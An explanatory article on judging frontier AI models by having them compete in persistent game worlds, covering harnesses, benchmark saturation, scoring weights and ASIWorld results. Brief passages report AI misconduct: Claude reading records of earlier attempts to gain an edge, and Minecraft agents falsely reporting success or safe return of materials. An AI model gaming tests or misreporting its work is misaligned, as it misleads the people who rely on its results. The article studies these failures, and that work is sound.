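# Evaluating frontier AI models by having them compete in long-running live games

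## What a live game evaluation is and why people run them

A live game evaluation is a test in which several AI models play the same game, usually against each other, and the organisers compare what each has achieved by the end. The game might be a chess match that ends within an hour or a simulated economy that runs for weeks. Interest in the method grew as written tests became less useful for telling the best models apart.

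The entrants are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, such as the leading members of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large models that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. California's law defines them more precisely, as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to The National Law Review.

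### From a model to an agent that plays

A model cannot play a game by itself. It takes in text, produces text and stops, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. To play, it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A model running in such a loop, where it observes, decides and acts through tools, is an agent. Scaffolding is a broader term for the harness and everything else people add to help the model play, such as prompts, notes, ready-made tools and coaching. Usage varies, however. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions that a model works from, while Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as the same thing, so it is worth checking what an evaluator means by either term.

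In an invented space trading game, the harness sends the model an observation showing that its ship is docked at station A with 400 credits and an empty hold, and that ore costs 10 credits a unit. The observation also includes a note, saved on an earlier turn, that station B was paying 14. The model calculates that 30 units would cost 300 credits and sell for 420, and that the trip uses 40 credits of fuel, which leaves a profit of 80. It responds with an action, a request to buy 30 units, which the harness passes to the game server. The server updates the world, so the agent now has 100 credits and 30 units of ore, and its purchase has pushed the price at A up to 11. This agent and every other agent at the station start their next turn from that new state. If a rival reaches B first and its sale drives the price there down to 11, the ore sells for only 330 credits and the agent loses 10 credits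 on the trip.

Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSumEval*, a software framework for contests between language models, write down the parts of any such game as

G = ⟨S, U, P, A, R, Next, Terminal⟩

S is the set of possible states, P the set of players, and A the set of actions open to them. U takes a state and a move and gives the next state. R assigns each player a score, Next determines who acts and what that player sees, and Terminal determines whether the game is over. The rules of chess already define nearly all of these, but the designer of the trading game has to invent them. That includes R, because a space economy has no built-in rule for whether the winner is the agent with the most credits or the one with the most ships.

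The trading game is a persistent world, a game whose state carries over so that earlier actions change what is possible later. Such a world has no natural end, so organisers usually set one. A season is one run from a fresh start to a fixed end, after which the organisers record the scores. They also set a budget, which limits the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), money, clock time or game actions an agent may use.

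All of this affects the score. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. It gives the example of its Claude Opus 4.5 model, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. After researchers fixed faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the two effects, so the example does not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold. Still, every score belongs to an agent configuration, meaning one model with one harness, one set of settings and one budget.

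### Why fixed question sets wear out

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They tend to fail because of saturation, where the best models all score near the maximum, and contamination, where the questions or answers end up in training data.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on saturation. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by the noise one would expect from a test of that size:

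R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

where m is the square root of the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which comes close to 1 when the gap is lost in the noise. On a 400-question test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 87%, the index is about 0.92. Had the fifth model scored 75%, it would be about 0.20.

Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, their threshold for high saturation. That share is sensitive to the formula, which uses the square root of the number of questions so that very large tests don't dominate. With the full 400 questions, the first example's index falls from 0.92 to 0.17. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full count on their own data, the benchmarks' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. They also found that keeping test questions private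 did not prevent saturation, though this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can also be good news, since many models scoring near the maximum on a sound test means that they have learned the task.

It can be hard to know whether a test is sound. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when its publisher, OpenAI, stopped using it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two checks. In one, engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found material faults in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so an honest solver with no inside knowledge might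 score no higher than about 84%.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than a task's reference number to do this, and even gave the line numbers of the change. Contamination also explains how GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In at least one of them, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

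OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than half a year later, on July 8, 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scores on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

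### What live opponents add

A game against live opponents has no fixed answers that could leak, because the right move depends on what the other players have just done, which they may never have done before. It also has no fixed top score, because the task gets harder as the opponents get better. Google gave both reasons in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* when it launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play strategy games against each other.

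Alyahya and colleagues add that people who compare models mostly want a ranking, which a contest produces directly. In one of their games, a model must write a math problem that it can solve and its opponent cannot. Copying a problem from training data is a poor strategy because the opponent was probably trained on it too. As a first check, they had models from Meta's Llama 3 family compete at chess and debate. Larger models generally won more, with one exception in debate, where a newer mid-sized model beat an older one almost six times its size. The method therefore ranks models roughly as expected, at least within a single family and when they differ greatly in size.

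Live opponents reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. Chess openings are widely available online, as are strategy guides for popular online games, and a model may have read them in training. Playing a memorised opening well is weaker evidence of ability than working it out.

A game can be hard to saturate without measuring anything useful. A coin-flipping tournament would never saturate, but it measures no skill. Specialised chess programs such as Stockfish have been stronger than any human for years, and Google concedes that they would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". Chess therefore leaves these models plenty of room to improve, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether a model that closes it will also be better at running a project or a business. The unsolved part of SWE-bench Verified also looked like room for improvement until a check found that some of the questions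 were flawed.

A contest score is also relative to the opponent pool, the set of agents it was earned against. If every agent in the pool improves by the same amount, the standings do not change. Organisers can address this with an anchor, a fixed opponent or human result that gives the score an outside reference point. In chess, the anchor could be Stockfish at a fixed setting.

Opponents also keep an evaluation from having a fixed ceiling, whereas a long game without them can be finished. In October 2026, a team of four of Google's Gemini 4 agents killed Minecraft's final boss, a dragon, without human intervention, as Dent (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. Tom's Hardware, in *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, adds that the team played on Easy difficulty, died 605 times and used an estimated $520 of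 tokens. An evaluator could still compare later teams on time, deaths or cost, but agents have already shown that they can beat the game at that setting.

### Short matches, seasons and open worlds

Three quite different designs produce a leaderboard of AI models playing games, and people often read the three leaderboards in the same way.

In repeated short matches, two or more agents play a game to its end, the board resets, and they play again. In Game Arena, for example, every model plays every other in more than a hundred matches, and the platform turns the results into a rating. Eight models would make 28 pairings and at least 2,800 games. Because each match starts afresh, a lucky win or an early blunder affects only one result and has little effect on the rating. This design cannot test whether an agent remembers what happened a week ago or can cope with the lasting consequences of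 a bad investment.

In live game evaluations such as Tencent's ASIWorld and Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses, all the agents start together in a shared world under common rules, and the effects of their actions carry over through the season. Anthropic warns evaluators to start every trial from a clean environment, because trials that share state are not independent. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts. A season shares state by design, so an early clash between two of ten agents can affect everything that follows for the other eight. Statistically, a season with ten agents is therefore much closer to one observation than to ten. The remedy is to run more seasons, which is expensive.

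Other live games are open worlds that anyone may enter, such as SpaceMolt, an online space game whose players are AI agents. Each agent has an operator, the person or team that enters it, builds its scaffolding and pays for it. Operators may join at different times and with very different budgets, and some coach their agents daily. Evaluators can see what people manage to do with agents when nobody restricts them, including things an organiser would not have thought to test. This is the weakest of these designs for comparing models, because the model is only one of many differences between the first-place and tenth-place entries.

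### From Neural MMO to EVE Online

Researchers were arguing for persistent worlds before the current language models existed. In 2019 OpenAI released Neural MMO, a research environment modelled on massively multiplayer online games, in which large numbers of players share one lasting world. OpenAI argued that existing environments were either complex but too narrow or open-ended but too simple, and that they lacked persistence and large populations. With no resets, an agent has to plan far ahead and cope with other agents that are changing their behaviour at the same time.

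The world was simple. At each tick, an agent saw the square of map around it, including the health, food, water and position of anyone there, and chose one movement and one attack. Water was unlimited, but food tiles ran out and grew back slowly, so agents had to compete for them. In training, an agent earned one point for every tick it stayed alive. OpenAI ran up to 128 agents at once in each of 100 copies of the world. To compare agents from different copies, it put agents with different training histories into one world, an idea it borrowed from commercial games, which sometimes merge the populations of two servers. Agents trained in larger populations consistently outlasted those trained in smaller ones.

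These agents were small neural networks that learned the game from scratch and could train on a single desktop processor. OpenAI was using them to compare training conditions. The ranking of rival companies' products began with Game Arena, which opened in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition among eight frontier models. The models played live opponents, but not in a persistent game.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is now trying for both with EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people have shared a single universe since 2003 and created its economy and politics. When the game's developer, formerly CCP Games, became independent as Fenris Creations in May 2026, it announced a research partnership with DeepMind, which would test models on an offline copy of the game, according to GamingOnLinux's *EVE Online developer goes independent* (2026). Google also bought a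 minority stake in the studio, according to Ashurst, a law firm that advised on the deal.

DeepMind explained its reasons for using EVE Online in August in *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), which lists four abilities the game requires: learning new skills without losing old ones, remembering over periods far longer than a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), planning over weeks or even years, and dealing with many other players who cooperate and compete. The work starts offline, away from human players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a newer game in the same universe where players can program parts of the world, to study how people and agents get on together. Agents would enter EVE Online proper only once their abilities were mature.

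So far the partnership has produced a help system, Aura Guidance, which uses Gemini to give new players advice drawn from real questions and answers. Moufarek and Bolton give no results for agents playing EVE, and none seem to have been published by early December 2026. They describe a research programme for DeepMind's own agents and don't mention a contest open to other companies' models.

Progress may be slow. DeepMind's game-playing agent, SIMA 2, has a fairly short memory of its interactions because a small context window keeps its responses fast, according to Scarr (2026) in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*. Fenris also cut jobs twice in November 2026, with most of the losses on EVE Frontier, which DeepMind plans to move to next, and a third game, EVE Vanguard, according to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs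 Pledge* (2026). The studio says that all three games will continue and that its plans for 2027 are on track.

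## Building the world and choosing what to score

The designer of a persistent world has to invent most of its rules, and each choice gives an advantage to some ways of playing, including some the designer never meant to reward.

### What persists

The state that carries over can be very small. CrucibleBench's *Old worlds for new agents* describes a text world of 12 rooms and 14 items, where items stay taken and the computer-controlled characters remember how the agent treated them. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to win the trust of the town watch. It found a signet ring, returned it to the captain and had his support by turn 14 of 50. This memory lasts only one run, which keeps runs separate and cheap. The project's 650 runs with 13 models cost $99.59, or about 15 cents each.

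Carrying more over from earlier play tests longer plans, but if an agent gets stuck early, evaluators can't learn how it would have handled the later parts of the game. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Minecraft, therefore tests the same progression in two ways. Agents play it through once, starting with nothing and with ten hours to kill the dragon. They also play it as eight separate stages, each starting in a prepared world with the equipment it requires.

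Persistence can also create shortcuts. In Tencent's *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an enemy can keep its wounds after it knocks out a character, so an agent can wear down a boss over several failed attempts. *ASIWorld* therefore treats finishing a fresh expedition and leaving alive as a separate achievement.

Designers who start from an existing game usually have to change it. *RS-SDK*, loopwork's toolkit for running bots in an unofficial version of the online game RuneScape, speeds up levelling, gives characters unlimited energy for running and removes the random events that the original game used against bots. It also turns chat off by default, because other players could use it for scams or prompt injection (text written to hijack a model's instructions). These changes make testing easier, but they prevent evaluators from comparing the results directly with human players'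 records.

### What agents see and whether the world waits

An agent can look at the screen as a person would, or the harness can describe the world to it in text. Xie and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by giving the same models three interfaces. In the first, the models saw screenshots and used a keyboard and mouse. The second replaced these with text descriptions and simple commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item. The third added ready-made routines for finding a path, gathering in bulk and fighting the dragon, and revealed objects hidden behind others.

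Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3 out of 100 on the eight stages with screenshots, 51.2 with simple commands and 98.9 with the routines. On 20 player-made maps, which include mazes, puzzles and jumping courses, the same changes raised its average only from 10.8 to 28.4 and then 39.6, because the routines were written for ordinary survival play. Each average comes from one run per task, but the differences on the stages are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

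The designer also decides whether the game pauses while a model generates a reply. Minecraft runs at 20 ticks a second, so it advances 600 ticks if a model takes 30 seconds to reply. When Xie and colleagues paused the game between calls, Opus 5.5's stage average with simple commands rose from 51.2 to 81.0. Pausing helped much less with screenshots, where no model completed a stage at any speed. The models' main difficulty there was interpreting the images.

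A world that keeps moving therefore tests speed as well as judgement. Companions Online's *MMO Bench* is designed to test both, because it evaluates models as companions for human players in an online game, where a clever but slow companion is little use. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test teamwork instead, so it adapts a real-time role-playing game to make the agents act one after another in a fixed order. This makes runs easier to reproduce and means a slow connection doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage. In a competitive game, the organiser would also have to rotate the order, since the first agent to move could always take the nearest ore.

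### Playing directly or writing programs

In direct play, the model chooses every move. Alternatively, it can write a program that plays for a while, read what happened and then write another. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four Gemini 4 agents that beat the game in October using only the second method. The agents wrote 2,783 programs using Mineflayer, a software library that handles basic actions such as walking to a point or digging. Half the programs ran for less than about 34 seconds.

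Programs let an agent do things that would be very hard with a mouse. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent threw an Eye of Ender, an item that flies towards the nearest stronghold, and had its program record the eye's position every 50 milliseconds. It repeated this from a second place and calculated where the two flight paths would cross if extended. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the room they needed. Programs also save agents from repeating work. Early in the run, an agent found a fault in the library's crafting command, and a helper function with the fix appears in 655 of the team's later programs.

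The drawback is that the score then depends heavily on programming ability, and the model may hardly be playing at all. *AutoHarness* (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the model doesn't play at all, on 16 one-player text games. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program for each game and revised it up to 256 times, and the finished program then played without any model. Compared with GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length about every move, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. Running them cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. *AutoHarness* predicts that two-player games will be much harder for a program, because it has to anticipate an opponent. In a live contest, programs should therefore be most useful for farming and building, and least useful against rivals who can learn to predict a fixed program's moves.

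### How long a season lasts

A season has to be long enough for agents to benefit from preparation. In *RuneBench*, a benchmark by Max Bittker, agents train one RuneScape skill at a time by writing code, with a folder of guides available. Tasks last 15 or 30 minutes, according to Bittker's *runebench* task list. Bittker tried shorter tasks, but they put models at a disadvantage if they were slow or spent many minutes reading before acting. The longer tasks are expensive to repeat, and Bittker acknowledges that the small number of runs makes the comparison between models noisy.

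Running the game faster helps only partly. Bittker's *rs-bench* describes an earlier version that ran the server at eight times normal speed. At that speed, half an hour of real time covers four hours of play, but eight minutes pass in the game for every minute the agent spends thinking.

A short season can miss late progress, as the Minecraft run shows. The team opened the way to the dragon after about 13 hours, then made little headway for the next eight. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars were healing the dragon, and how to reach them. The dragon died six hours later. If the run had ended at hour 20, the team would have looked permanently stuck.

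Some agents don't use all the time they have. In LiveCraft, GPT-6 Astra itself ended all 16 of its screenshot runs on the stages with most of the time left. In the ten-hour game with simple commands, it stopped after half an hour and scored 7.9. When the world paused between calls, it played for the full ten hours and scored 43.4, in line with the other models. Its low score was due more to stopping early than to an inability to play. In ASIWorld, Lin and colleagues sent every agent the same short prompt at fixed intervals, telling it to continue. This is reasonable unless the organiser wants to know whether agents keep going without being prompted.

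### What wealth, milestones and survival reward

Final wealth is easy to measure, and it suits a trading game because players compete for money. But it gives agents a reason to stop investing and sell whatever they can as the end approaches. In the invented space trading game, an agent that buys a 300-credit drill on the last day finishes 300 credits poorer. The organiser could count goods at their market price instead, but agents can manipulate that price. An agent with 1,000 units of ore at 10 credits each has ore worth 10,000 credits. If it buys one more unit from a friendly agent for 100 credits, all its ore is worth about 100,000 credits at the latest price. Using an average price over several days makes this manipulation more expensive.

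Wealth also compounds. Two agents that start with 400 credits and whose wealth grows at 5% and 4% a day will have about 7,470 and 4,210 credits after 60 days. The gain from a lucky trade in the first week can compound too, so two similar agents can finish with very different wealth.

Other running totals have a related problem. RuneBench first scored the total experience points an agent gained, and agents often won by repeating a simple task with as few pauses as possible. Bittker concluded that this "punished exploration" and instead scored the highest rate of gain in any 15-second window. Winning agents then moved between locations and tried new methods as they levelled up. But the new score could also unintentionally reward an agent for saving up materials for most of the task and using them all in one burst.

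Milestones avoid these problems by counting specific achievements. MMO Bench has six in its basic survival test: cut wood, mine stone, craft an axe, kill a deer, kill a wolf and cook meat. The software records each milestone the first time it appears in the game's event stream. Every run uses the same map and is capped at 150 turns and 500,000 tokens. Of the three small models that Companions Online lists, the best reached four milestones and the others reached two each. Such a test is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but six yes-or-no results can't separate models that are close in ability, and an agent gets no credit for repeating an achievement or doing it well.

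A longer list of checkpoints gives finer scores, but those scores may not show whether an agent reached the goal. LiveCraft's ten-hour game has 76 checkpoints, each worth about 1.3 points. Only one run, by Claude Opus 5.5 with the ready-made routines and a paused world, killed the dragon. It scored 96.1 but did not count as a complete solution because the agent had missed three other checkpoints.

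Milestone scores also leave out setbacks along the way. LiveCraft, for example, records deaths but doesn't deduct points for them. With screenshots in a running world, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.7 on LiveCraft's stages, close to Opus 5.5's 30.3, but it died 27 times per run, while Opus 5.5 died 8.6 times.

Taking points off for deaths would not always be right either, because dying can be a sensible tactic. Some of the deaths in the Minecraft run were deliberate. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other. With nobody left there, the game unloaded that part of the world and reset the dragon. Human players also use the jump as a shortcut home, since a dead player wakes up in bed.

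Survival scores can reward doing nothing, too. GPT-6 Astra had the fewest deaths in LiveCraft's screenshot runs, 2.9 per stage, mainly because it stopped early. It died 7.4 times per hour of game time, close to Opus 5.5's 8.2. When only the last survivor wins, the score may instead reward hostility. Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, put eleven models through 30 such games. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. Liang points out that most people would prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most real uses.

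The organiser should read any scored outcome from the game's own records, because agents' reports can be false. In the Minecraft run, one agent's program reported a success that had not happened. Another agent burned to death while carrying valuable materials and reported one second later that it was bringing them back.

### Fourteen agents in ASIWorld

ASIWorld combines most of these choices in one season. Each agent controls a character that needs food and rest and can gather materials, make equipment, build a house and explore dungeons. The agent sees only its character's surroundings and relies on what it remembers of other places, which may have changed since. It can give orders directly or write programs that keep running in the game between calls to the model.

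Lin and colleagues released 14 agents into a new world at the same moment and left them alone for seven hours. Every agent had the same instructions and tools, and all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which may suit some models better than others. The agents could read the game's public guide but not search the web, and they had no ready-made tools for the game.

The scores came from the server's records and from snapshots of every character taken every five minutes. Because the snapshots could miss what happened between them, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks for staying fed even though it briefly ran out of food.

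Each agent received a score from 0 to 100 in four domains, plus a composite score that determined its rank. The last column of the table also shows the plain average of each agent's four domain scores and the rank the agent would have based on that average.

| Rank | Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Actions | Composite | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 8,039 | 48.7 | 44.4 (6) |
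| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 14,607 | 47.6 | 57.1 (1) |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 18,439 | 46.0 | 51.4 (4) |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 1,935 | 44.9 | 53.1 (3) |
| 5 | Muse Wonder | 60.6 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 10,532 | 44.8 | 54.7 (2) |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 2,637 | 38.9 | 46.3 (5) |
| 7 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 59.7 | 2.5 | 63.6 | 30.0 | 4,906 | 31.4 | 39.0 (7) |
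| 8 | Grok 4.7 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 9,657 | 30.0 | 29.7 (8=) |
| 9 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 11,415 | 29.6 | 29.7 (8=) |
| 10 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.9 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 34.7 | 13,117 | 25.2 | 26.5 (10) |
| 11 | GLM-5.3 | 45.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 5,985 | 23.5 | 22.9 (11) |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 3,308 | 22.3 | 20.9 (12) |
| 13 | Kimi K3 | 32.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 2,270 | 21.7 | 20.7 (13) |
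| 14 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 4,298 | 18.5 | 20.4 (14) |

Survival scores hardly separated the better agents. Eight of the 14 scored between 59.6 and 60.9, partly because no agent cooked more than one of the five kinds of meal. Combat was much harder. Only four agents got past the first floor of a dungeon, and only Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 beat a boss. Nine agents started building a house, and five finished.

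### How the weights decide the winner

Two formulas turn these achievements into a rank. The first gives the score in one domain:

P = 100 × Σ(w·x) / Σw

Here x is the share of the available content that an agent has completed, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of that item. Early achievements have a weight of 1, mid-game achievements 2 and late achievements 3, so that tutorial steps can't outweigh the hardest parts. In survival, the items are food variety (weight 1), farming (2), staying fed (2) and cooked meals (3). An agent that finds three of the 11 foods, completes all the farming steps, stays fed throughout and cooks one of the five meals gets 100 × (3/11 + 2 + 2 + 3/5) / 8 = 60.9, the score Opus 5.5 received.

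The second formula combines the four domains:

S = 0.20 × survival + 0.35 × combat + 0.15 × building + 0.30 × crafting

Lin and colleagues set these weights according to how much content each domain has and how many steps depend on earlier ones. Combat covers nine regions and crafting has three levels of equipment, so either can occupy an agent for the whole season. Building gets the least weight because it is a single project, and an agent gains nothing more from it after finishing the house. This reasoning is sensible, but the weights make the ranking depend on how much of each activity the developers put into the game. Someone who wants to know which model is best at long construction projects has no reason to use the same weights.

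The choice of weights decides which model ranks first. Opus 5.5 leads the composite with 48.7, although it placed no house pieces. With equal weights, it drops to sixth with 44.4, behind Opus 5 (57.1), Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even moving one percentage point of weight from combat to building puts Opus 5 ahead of Opus 5.5, 48.6 to 48.4.

Each domain's influence on the composite score also differs from its stated weight, because it depends on how far apart the agents score. Combat has the largest weight, but its scores ranged only from 0 to 31.4, so it can separate two agents by at most 11 points on the composite. Building has less than half that weight but separates them by up to 15 points, because its scores ranged from 0 to 100.

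Equal weights also involve a judgement, because they count one finished house as much as clearing every dungeon and beating all eight bosses, which no agent came close to doing. The safest conclusions hold under any weights. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat MiMo V2.6 Pro in all four domains, and Opus 5.5 beat Grok 4.7 in three and tied with it on building. The same six models lead the table under both the composite and the plain average, though in a different order. Organisers can help by publishing the domain scores, as Lin and colleagues did, and by fixing the weights before the season starts.

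Opus 5.5 scored zero for building, but it may have been able to build. An agent that spends hours in dungeons has less time to build a house, and one season gives only one observation of how it divides its time. Lin and colleagues also publish a grid of 24 more specific results, which don't affect the ranking. The grid marks whether an agent failed at something or never reached the point of trying, which helps readers avoid mistaking an agent's choice of activity for a lack of ability.

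### Sudden progress and a missing lock

The stronger agents spent the first part of the season reading guides, testing how the game worked and fixing their programs, then advanced quickly once a program ran reliably. Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each built their houses in one such burst. Agents that mostly gave one order at a time reached a few early milestones and then stopped advancing. Tutorial results did not predict the final result, since 12 of the 14 agents completed at least nine of the ten introductory courses.

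The number of actions did not track final rank either. Gemini 4 Argon came fourth with 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and came tenth. Lin and colleagues credit the difference to programs that replaced repetitive orders. The timing of the bursts fits that explanation, but they did not test it by running the agents without programs. Better models may both write better programs and make better plans. Fewer actions also did not always go with a higher rank, since Sonnet 5.5 took the most and came third.

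Most agents eventually recovered from mistakes that the game reported to them, though some were very slow. MiMo V2.6 Pro received 468 refusals for choosing invalid building sites, yet the grid lists "yes" for its recovery, the same as for an agent that moved after one refusal.

Agents did worse when nothing prompted them. A house has 37 pieces and takes hundreds of actions to gather and assemble, and the game displays a count of the pieces in place. A door lock needs only two units of wood and one of stone, and the guide explains it on the same page as the house, but the count doesn't include it. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both reached 37 out of 37 and moved on without fitting a lock. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents took the full count to mean the job was finished. However, an agent that decided it didn't need a lock would get the same score.

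The lock accounts for three of the 11 units of weight in building, or about 4.1 points on the composite. With the lock, Sonnet 5.5 would have scored about 50.1 and come first.

### Little cooperation

The agents shared a world but almost never worked together. No agent managed any of the three forms of cooperation in ASIWorld's grid: trading food, exploring a dungeon as a group, and trading or sharing property. In the only completed trade, Gemini 4 Argon gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two units of cloth for one unit of wood. Two pairs of agents formed parties, but neither pair entered a dungeon together.

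One likely reason is that the agents had no free-text chat, which made it hard to agree on a place and time or to arrange a trade before the offer expired. Cooperation also earned nothing directly, because none of its three forms counts towards the composite.

Chat alone does not solve the problem. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that had three hours in Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization" and could message each other freely. They sent about 5,900 messages and set up written rules, permits and a ration ledger, but spent the run in crowded shelters with little food.

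A designer who wants to measure cooperation can set tasks that no agent can complete alone. Shu and colleagues did this in AgentWorld with teams of three to 20 agents that had different skills and could chat. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four mostly small models tested, completed 52% of the 100 main tasks. The researchers also estimated the share of a team's actions that contributed to success. The best model scored 0.32, which they take to mean that less than a third of its actions were useful. But they count every failed task as zero, so this score implies that about 62% of actions contributed in the tasks that succeeded.

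The four Gemini agents in Minecraft shared a chat, a memory and a single goal, and they helped each other. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the way to the dragon. It and a teammate told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The third agent picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

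## Choosing the software around the model

All 14 agents in ASIWorld used the same harness, Claude Code. An organiser could also let each company use its own, or accept harnesses built by anyone. This choice can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model at the same effort setting scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another.

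### Pokémon in 2025

The problem first drew wide attention when AI models played Pokémon. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, in which the player explores a map, trains creatures and collects eight badges. Claude had won three badges in Anthropic's own tests, but on the stream it spent days stuck in one cave. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game.

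Many viewers took this to mean that Gemini was the better player, although Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, had built it a much more helpful harness. The harness read the game's memory, described the map in text, marked the squares the character could walk on, and recorded explored areas. Gemini could also hand route-finding and boulder puzzles to separate copies of itself with specialised instructions. Claude worked mainly from screenshots, with a simpler navigation tool, and neither stream showed how it would have done with Gemini's harness. Gemini's first run took about 813 hours, during which Zhang kept improving the harness. A second run with the finished harness took about half as long. Zhang warned viewers not to compare the two models, since they had different tools and information.

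Later models needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only images of the screen. OpenAI was therefore puzzled when the model scored just 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games.

### What a harness does between moves

Those puzzle games are ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by acting. The games have one player and wait for each move, so they are not live games. But a run can last hundreds of actions, and researchers can repeat it with the same model and different software. That makes ARC-AGI-3 the best-measured case of what a harness contributes.

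The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min[(h/a)², 1.15]

A game's score is the average of S over its levels, weighted by level number, up to a cap that depends on the levels completed. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first of three levels, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

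The harness first has to turn the game into a form the model can read. LiveCraft showed that the choice of form can decide the result when a model struggles with images. The choice seems to matter less in ARC-AGI-3, where two agent systems using Claude Opus 5 both completed all 183 public levels. NVIDIA's system, AVO, sent the model each board as a grid of text (NVIDIA, 2026), while a rival system, VISTA, mainly sent pictures.

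However, a board written as text takes up about 4,096 tokens, one for each cell. ARC Prize's official harness kept up to 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 boards. The shortest games that one research team's agents regularly finished took 150 to 270 actions, so an agent's first moves would drop out of the history well before the end of even these games.

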